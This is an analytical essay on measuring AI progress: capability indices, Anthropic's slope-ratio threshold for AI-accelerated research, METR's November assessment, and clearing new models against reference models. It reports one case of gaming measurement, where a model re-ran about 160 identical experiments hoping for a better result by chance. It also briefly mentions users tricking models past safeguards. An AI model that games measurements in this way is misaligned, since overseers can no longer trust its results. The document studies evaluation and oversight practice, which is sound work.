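The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. It checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

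Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher than the others and improving two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where training is easiest because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

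An index could in principle give early warning of another acceleration, for instance if AI began to automate AI research. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

### Does general capability have a y-axis?

All of this assumes that equal distances on the index mean equal amounts of progress. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. An argument from 2026 is that no such scale exists for general capability, and that graphs of AI progress have no good y-axis.

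The mathematics supports much of this argument. Define a model's strength as *S* = e<sup>0.1*C*</sup> and a test's strength as *T* = e<sup>0.1*D*</sup>. For a test with a slope of 0.1, the ECI formula becomes

expected score = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

Other slopes only add an exponent. The two versions make identical predictions, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. On the first scale, the step from 130 to 150 is the same size as the step from 150 to 170, but on the second, the later step is 7.4 times as large. A steady gain of 14 points a year on the first scale is a fourfold increase every year on the second. The data determine the order of the models, but the distances between them depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose.

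Time horizons have the same ambiguity. They rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. That is a larger gain in hours than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is only a little over one doubling, after many earlier ones. Although hours are a real unit, a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

I think the best reply is that some findings hold under any smooth stretching of the scale. Suppose progress suddenly goes from 6 points a year to 14. Stretching the scale multiplies both rates by the same factor at the moment of the change, so the later rate is still 2.3 times the earlier one, and the sudden change is not just a product of the chosen units. This matters for Anthropic's version of the index, which the company uses to compare recent and earlier rates of improvement. The reply is weaker for averages over long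 periods, because the scale may be stretched by different amounts at the start and the end.

It also doesn't help if part of the scale is stretched or compressed. Suppose a new test has a true slope of 0.2, but the fit estimates it as 0.1. When models rise from 20% to 80% on that test, the index shows a gain of 28 points, but the true gain is 14. Epoch estimates each benchmark's slope separately, which should prevent most such errors. But its fit pulls unusual slopes towards those of the other benchmarks, and it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve.

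Such an error could have appeared in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new tests of reasoning. METR's tasks also combine two kinds of test, single steps that take seconds and longer tasks that require many steps in a row. If both scales are stretched where easier tests give way to harder ones, the fact that both show an acceleration is weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematics index also combines several tests of different difficulty, while WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single test.

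That pattern fits a measurement error, but it fits Epoch's explanation equally well. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they score would help to separate the two. If the change of speed remained, new tests tailored to reasoning models could not be causing it. The dispute matters much less for a cut-off set at a particular level of the index, because stretching the scale doesn't change which models are above the cut-off.

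## A threshold set on the speed of progress

Stretching an index can change how fast models appear to improve, even though it doesn't change which models are above a given level. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds depends on that speed: AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which Anthropic takes to mean roughly two years of progress in one. The worry is a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. Anthropic began tracking this threshold with its own index in April 2026, and by November an outside evaluator's best estimate was just below the cut-off.

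### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because of automated research. The definition of acceleration is stricter in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

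| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions | Double that rate, and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations |
| Cause | Automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling | The same |
| Outlook | If the trend continues, it "could lead" to greater acceleration | If the trend continues, it "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration |

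Suppose Anthropic would expect its index to rise by 14 points a year without AI's help, but the index once sustained a rise of 18 points a year for three generations. A rate of 28 points a year, twice the expected rate, would meet the threshold in version 3.1, while version 3.4 would require 36, twice the rate sustained earlier.

The new comparison also excludes a case that the old wording covered. If human-led progress were about to slow from 14 points a year to 7 and AI made up the difference, AI would be doubling the pace. This would no longer meet the threshold, because the index would keep rising at the same rate as before.

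The threshold specifies a cause because progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as more staff or computing power. For example, the best public ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, a change Epoch AI links to the rise of reasoning models.

If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. Anthropic also plans further measures, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work. It doesn't have to stop, and it promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

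### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

The measurement first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. Anthropic took Epoch's code for the ECI, added its own data, and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't comparable with a public ECI score.

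Anthropic then keeps the highest score for each of its models and drops any model that didn't beat all its predecessors. This leaves only a small number of points. It plots them over time, picks one model as a breakpoint and fits a line that bends there. The slope ratio is

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio of the growth rate after the breakpoint to the rate before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

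The higher ratio depends on two models released two months apart. An error of 2 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by 12 points a year, and the ratio by about 0.8. Anthropic says the error bars on that score are quite large, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capabilities precisely.

The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two samples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives intervals about half as wide as they would be if each refit used a fresh set of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

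Putting the breakpoint just before the newest model makes it easy to find a bend. Epoch AI applies a stricter test to its own data. It compares a straight line with a bent one and accepts the bend only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Anthropic instead refitted its index as of each past release date, to check whether every model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods.

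Anthropic uses the ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI probably hasn't sped it up. If progress has sped up, the cause still needs to be investigated.

### What a slope ratio needs from a scale

The zero and unit of an index are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes. If every score *y* becomes *a* + *ky*, where *k* is positive, both slopes are multiplied by *k* and their ratio stays the same. For example, scores of 100, 110 and 130 in successive years show gains of 10 and 20, a ratio of 2. Doubling these scores and adding 1,000 gives 1,200, 1,220 and 1,260, with gains of 20 and 40, so the ratio is still 2.

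Other changes do affect it, even if they keep every model in the same order:

| | Original index | Relabelled index |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 100 |
| Second year | 110 | 110 |
| Third year | 130 | 120 |
| Yearly gains | 10, then 20 | 10, then 10 |
| Slope ratio | 2 | 1 |

Progress has doubled on one index and stayed constant on the other. In general,

new ratio = old ratio × (stretch after the breakpoint / stretch before it),

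where the stretch is the new length of that part of the scale divided by its old length. Here the relabelling leaves the first 10 points alone and squeezes the next 20 into 10, so the new ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A threshold on speed therefore requires an interval scale. The ECI formula can't guarantee one, because the exponential version of the scale fits the data equally well. On that version, steady progress of 14 ECI points a year gives a slope ratio of about 4 every year, so progress would look as if it had always been accelerating dramatically.

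Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by giving an example of double speed. In the example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth nine times as much compute. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The example measures progress by the logarithm of this effective compute. This definition is clear, but the AECI matches it only if its points rise linearly with that logarithm, and the fit doesn't ensure that they do.

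Measuring progress in years of the old trend doesn't avoid the problem. On this measure, a model is a year ahead if the old trend would have taken another year to reach its score. But the newest models score higher than any model on the old trend did, so someone has to extend that trend upward, and the result again depends on the scale.

Errors at the top of the scale distort the ratio most, because they affect only the later slope. If a shortage of hard benchmarks made the index overstate distances there by 20%, a reported ratio of 1.9 would really be about 1.6.

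The baseline also has to stay fixed. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and stays there, the ratio of each year's progress to the previous year's will be 2 for one year and then return to 1. Anthropic's definition avoids this by comparing current progress with the rate before AI contributed much.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted in April that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace.

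Anthropic first attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the models then available. If true, this settles the matter for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic kept the details secret and acknowledged that its most direct evidence was also the hardest to substantiate in public.

Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns a model's future effect on progress. Any AI help reflected in the rise up to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview hadn't yet helped to build anything. This is correct, but it weakens the ratio as a rule-out test too. A flat trend couldn't have shown that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, because any effect it had on research would appear only in its successors' scores.

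The third argument was that technical staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress speeds up by much less than researchers do. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what staff reported.

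A common way to model this is

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of researchers)<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *a* measures how much progress depends on researchers' labour. If a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, *a* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 1.3 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a different assumption. Labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in the search for better algorithms, so *a* is 0.5 for that part of progress. The rest comes from growth in training compute, which AI doesn't speed up. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and researchers would have to work 6 to 9 times as fast. Cotra also reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times by November. The two sets of assumptions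 turn these reports into very different rates of progress:

| Reported speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of progress with *a* = 0.19 | Speed-up of progress on Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (April) | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 12 times (November) | 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Anthropic's conclusion for April holds on either set of figures. By November, by the same argument, progress is well below the threshold on one set and above it on the other. Cotra would lower the November figures somewhat, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A sustained doubling might then need a speed-up of about 10 times, which is still less than the staff reported.

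The reports are weak evidence. The April figure came from an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research.

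Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to use researchers' output to estimate the speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the speed-up from coding agents alone is above two in every economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. Even if it is right, a speed-up of slightly more than two is far too small to double progress on either set of assumptions.

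Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's idea rather than come up with its own. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it checked only the positive claims. Checks like these can show that a contribution was overstated, but they would miss contributions that nobody noticed and any acceleration that came from thousands of small time savings.

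Anthropic relied more on its everyday experience with Mythos Preview than on any of the four. In that experience, the model was nowhere near able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model had finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. The formal research tasks didn't help because the model had already passed nearly all of them. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

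### A jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card fits a single line through the company's eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because the method ignores models that don't set a new record.

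This suggested that Mythos Preview might have been a single jump on an otherwise steady trend. A jump and a lasting increase in speed both raise the slope ratio, but only the lasting increase keeps it high as the later period gets longer. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, one jump of 5.8 points gives a ratio of 1.4 over one year and 1.2 over two.

Later estimates pointed to a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's November assessment was in the news, and about 1.7 times from a Haiku model's card. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the figure to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos Preview could still explain the figures for the public models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are included.

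These figures are lower than most of the April range, but that doesn't mean progress slowed. In April the later period included at most a few models, so one unusually good model could raise the ratio to 4.3. By November the later period covered a full year.

The unreleased models had become a substantial part of the evidence. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. A ratio calculated from public scores would have left that model out.

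In the August risk report that Axios described, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since no measurement in this area is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

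### METR's November assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own assessment, published on 5 November. A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

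METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

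When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be a fair estimate for Anthropic. The difference between the estimates matters because the policy refers to the pace of AI progress without specifying whether that means Anthropic's or the whole field's.

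METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

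Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see the AECI result but not most of METR's reasons for believing it, or how METR arrived at 80%. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed.

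METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the later slope less certain than the earlier one.

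### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's two main findings were that the pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason it is still that fast. These match the two main conditions in the policy.

The case is strong but not conclusive. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2, before allowing for other ways of analysing the data. Version 3.4 also requires progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's baseline began in March 2024, about when the public frontier sped up, so the baseline rate is probably close to that fastest rate. But METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate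 might be too high.

The share of the acceleration due to AI also matters. If the pace of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI explains 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. In April, Anthropic wrote that it cared about the part of the acceleration attributable to AI, and by that standard 1.7 falls short of a doubling. But the policy requires only that total progress double and that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. An 80% share meets the second condition, so the remaining doubt is whether 1.9 is close enough to 2.

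The threshold should probably be treated as crossed before there is clear proof that the ratio exceeds 2, because Anthropic intended it to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration became extreme. A ratio of exactly 2 has no special significance, and the index responds to a new model's help only after that model has helped to build another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

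Anthropic's position changed within days. In the week of METR's assessment, it filed an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model hadn't met the threshold, but called its own assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus again the next day and announced that it had met the threshold.

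The last two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the AECI ratio never had to reach 2. Relying on a forecast makes up for the delay in the index but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment.

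## Clearing a new model by comparison with an old one

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how fast the company's models were improving. Nobody can study every new model that closely, so developers often compare a new model with a reference model, an earlier one they have already judged acceptable to release. If the new model is no more capable, they release it on the same terms.

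### Two arguments from comparison

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry body's members, sets out three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that an attacker would need to cause severe harm, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation assessment simulates a large part of an attack, for example by measuring how much more often novices complete a harmless stand-in for it with the model's help. In principle, a developer starts with the comparison and moves on to the more demanding assessments only if the comparison is inconclusive, though in practice the order varies.

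A comparison can support two arguments. One is an argument from weakness. If a developer released an old model without safeguards because it was too weak to be dangerous, an even weaker new model doesn't need them either. The same reasoning applied to the runner who fell into the ditch.

The other is an argument from similar safeguards. If the old model was dangerous without safeguards but acceptable with them, a new model of similar ability should be acceptable with similar safeguards. This argument needs more evidence, because the safeguards have to work as well on the new model as on the old one. If users can more easily trick the new model into answering harmful requests, it can be riskier than the old model even if it is no more capable.

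The argument from weakness now applies to few leading models. Anthropic treats even Claude Sonnet 4.6 as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, although it isn't certain that the model can.

A new model that slightly outperforms every reference model may still pass if it is far from the threshold. Suppose the cut-off on a test is 60%, the reference model scored 20% and the new one scores 24%. Even an error of 10 points would leave the new model well below the cut-off. If the scores were 55% and 59%, the same 4-point gain would bring the new model within one point of the cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may also decide in advance that a certain performance gain or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the threshold seems distant.

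### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic compared the model with earlier ones for each of four risks. At the time, Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model, and Claude Fable 5 was the strongest it offered to the general public.

| Risk | Compared with | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mythos 5 | Similar or slightly better scores, but weaker overall | Same protections as Opus 4.8 |
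| Automated AI research | Mythos 5 | Comparable | Threshold not crossed |
| Cyberattacks | Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | Between the two | Fable 5's safeguards, with one relaxed |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Fable 5 | No more capable overall, and no more worrying in its behaviour | Risk still "very low" |

The cyber comparison is the most straightforward. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks, Opus 5 produced 99 and Opus 4.8 produced two. Anthropic gave Opus 5 almost the same safeguards it had designed for Fable 5, but let all users search source code for flaws, because this helps programmers fix them.

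The biological comparison is harder to assess. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5, largely because of its performance on a longer project. The task was to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, and it kept getting stuck checking its own work. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. The other delivered no designs and produced no output for its last eight hours.

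The difference is striking, but it comes from only three runs. If both models had an even chance of finishing such a project, one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would happen by chance one time in eight. Anthropic had seen Opus 5 get stuck in the same way on other tasks, which makes its conclusion more believable, but it acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale.

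Because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5's capabilities didn't exceed those of Mythos 5, it ran only automated biological tests. It skipped expert attacks and trials with human participants, which would have been among the best ways to check that conclusion.

The fact that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 also doesn't explain why Opus 4.8's protections are enough for it, since Opus 5 did significantly better than Opus 4.8 on the biological tests. The decision makes sense only if all models between two of Anthropic's thresholds need the same protections. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, but concluded that it can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Much of this apparently relative argument therefore depends on an absolute judgment about which thresholds Opus 5 has crossed.

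### What the comparison takes for granted

Comparing a new model with an old one can clear the new model only if the old one was judged correctly. On Anthropic's index, the AECI, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margins of error. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research, for the same two reasons it gave for Mythos 5. But METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed that threshold. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, the similarity between the two models is a reason to worry about Opus 5.

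The tests must also cover the skills that make a model dangerous, and be sensitive enough to detect a difference in them. Medical researchers have the same problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. *Through the looking glass* explains that an ordinary trial too insensitive to detect a drug's benefit will probably fail, but an equally insensitive non-inferiority trial may succeed, because finding no difference is the desired result. A saturated benchmark can likewise make a much stronger model look equal to its reference model.

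Careless testing has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. In AI testing, a new model can wrongly look no stronger than the old one if testers know how to get the best out of the old model but not yet the new one.

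A new model may also have an ability that the reference model lacked. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples, and warns that such a model may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on the usual benchmarks. A model that could watch a novice's experiment on video and point out mistakes might be more dangerous than one that knew more virology but could only read text. Other new abilities, such as a longer memory for text, may add little to what an attacker could already do.

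Finally, the world may have changed since the developer cleared the reference model. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) calls the equivalent medical assumption "constancy": the established treatment must still work as well as it did in its original trials. If bacteria have become resistant to an old antibiotic, a new drug that only matches it does little good. Similarly, an old AI model can become more dangerous without changing, because attackers have built better software around it or found ways past its safeguards. A new model that matches it is then more dangerous than the old one was when the developer cleared it. Developers can check for this by retesting the reference model with current tools.

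### Small steps add up

No two models score exactly alike, so a workable rule has to allow small increases. If each release may be up to 5% better than the previous one, then after *n* releases the latest model may be 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> times as good as the original. Comparing every release with the same reference model avoids this growth:

| Releases | Limit if each is compared with the previous one | Limit if each is compared with the original |
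|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 34% | 5% |
| 15 | 108% | 5% |

A rule that allows any increase too small to be statistically significant has the same weakness, and it is more lenient when the tests are less precise. The margin of error on Opus 5's AECI score was more than 4 points in either direction. A developer that accepted every model within 4 points of the last could allow a total increase of 24 points over six releases without any of the six comparisons showing a significant difference. Anthropic's earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, so 24 points would be about 21 months of progress at that rate. Anthropic doesn't clear models on this score alone.

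In medicine, this problem is called biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next generation of trials. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development gives an example starting with a drug that cures 80% of patients. If each new drug may be about a tenth less effective than the last, the third needs to cure only 65% and the fourth 58%. The 14th drug probably has no benefit, yet it could still count as equal to the original.

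Regulators set a margin that limits how much less effective each new drug can be than the established one. The margin typically preserves at least half of the established drug's effect. But *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin doesn't prevent treatment effects from degrading on average.

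A better remedy is to tie the margin to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress* recommends that makers of migraine drugs base their margins at least partly on the older drug's trials against placebo. If the original drug helps 40 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, a rule preserving half that effect would require every later drug to help at least 20 more. If each drug had to preserve only half the effect of its immediate predecessor, the second could help as few as 20 more, the third 10 and the fourth five.

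Researchers can also include a placebo group in the new trial, which shows directly whether either drug works. A draft guideline from the EMA, Europe's medicines regulator, distinguishes absolute efficacy, shown by beating a placebo, from relative efficacy, shown by matching an existing drug. But a placebo group would often be unethical if it meant withholding a treatment known to save lives.

AI developers are in an easier position because they can rerun an absolute test on any model without denying anyone treatment. For each risk, they could keep one thoroughly tested reference model and replace it only with one that has been through the full set of tests. Some existing practices help to break the chain of comparisons, such as the Frontier Model Forum's triggers for fuller assessment and the risk reports in which Anthropic periodically reassesses all its models together.

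### Europe's rule for "similarly safe" models

The EU has adopted a formal version of this comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines a "safe reference model" for a particular risk as one whose provider has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. Models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify. Either way, the company making the comparison must know the reference model's characteristics well and have no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

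A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, quick-to-run benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference model, except by what the Code calls "a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models, for instance in their capabilities or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

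Providers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but they must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in measurement.

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't need independent evaluators to test the model before release, and it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. It must still assess the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

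These savings are considerable. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations, so a company that released a small update every month would be testing almost constantly. Evaluators with enough domain knowledge are also scarce, and their time is better spent on models that might be more dangerous.

The conditions cover most of the premises described above and are fairly strict. With Mythos 5 as its reference model, Opus 5 would have met the benchmark condition for biological risk only if its higher scores counted as minor gains. The Code also makes it harder to chain comparisons by requiring a full assessment of newer reference models. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

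Two gaps remain. Models from before July 2025 can serve as reference models without having had the full assessment. The Code's definitions also don't make clear whether a model that skipped outside testing because it was "similarly safe" can itself become a reference model. If it can, minor gains could accumulate from one model to the next.

### When the market sets the standard

Some rules compare a model with whatever else is available, including other companies' models. These rules are based on marginal risk, the risk with a release minus the risk without it. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, another one may add little to what they can do.

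The Code's security rules don't require a provider to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense, since few thieves would steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at one dangerous skill, so the comparison should be made separately for each risk.

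The AI Act also defines systemic risk relative to other models, as risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They urged the Commission to keep the number that low, because hundreds of models may soon exceed the Act's compute threshold. Keeping it low would let a small regulator concentrate on the newest dangers, but a model could then drop out of the rules because others had overtaken it, even if it was as dangerous as ever.

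OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its competitors. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

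OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may not remain. Anthropic's limited promise to delay development also works as a competitor clause, because it doesn't apply if a rival may soon have a comparable model.

Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If a rival has already released a dangerous system with weak safeguards, strict rules at one careful company may do little to protect the public while legitimate users move to the rival. The clauses also make companies say in advance what they would do under competitive pressure, and OpenAI's conditions would at least make a change visible.

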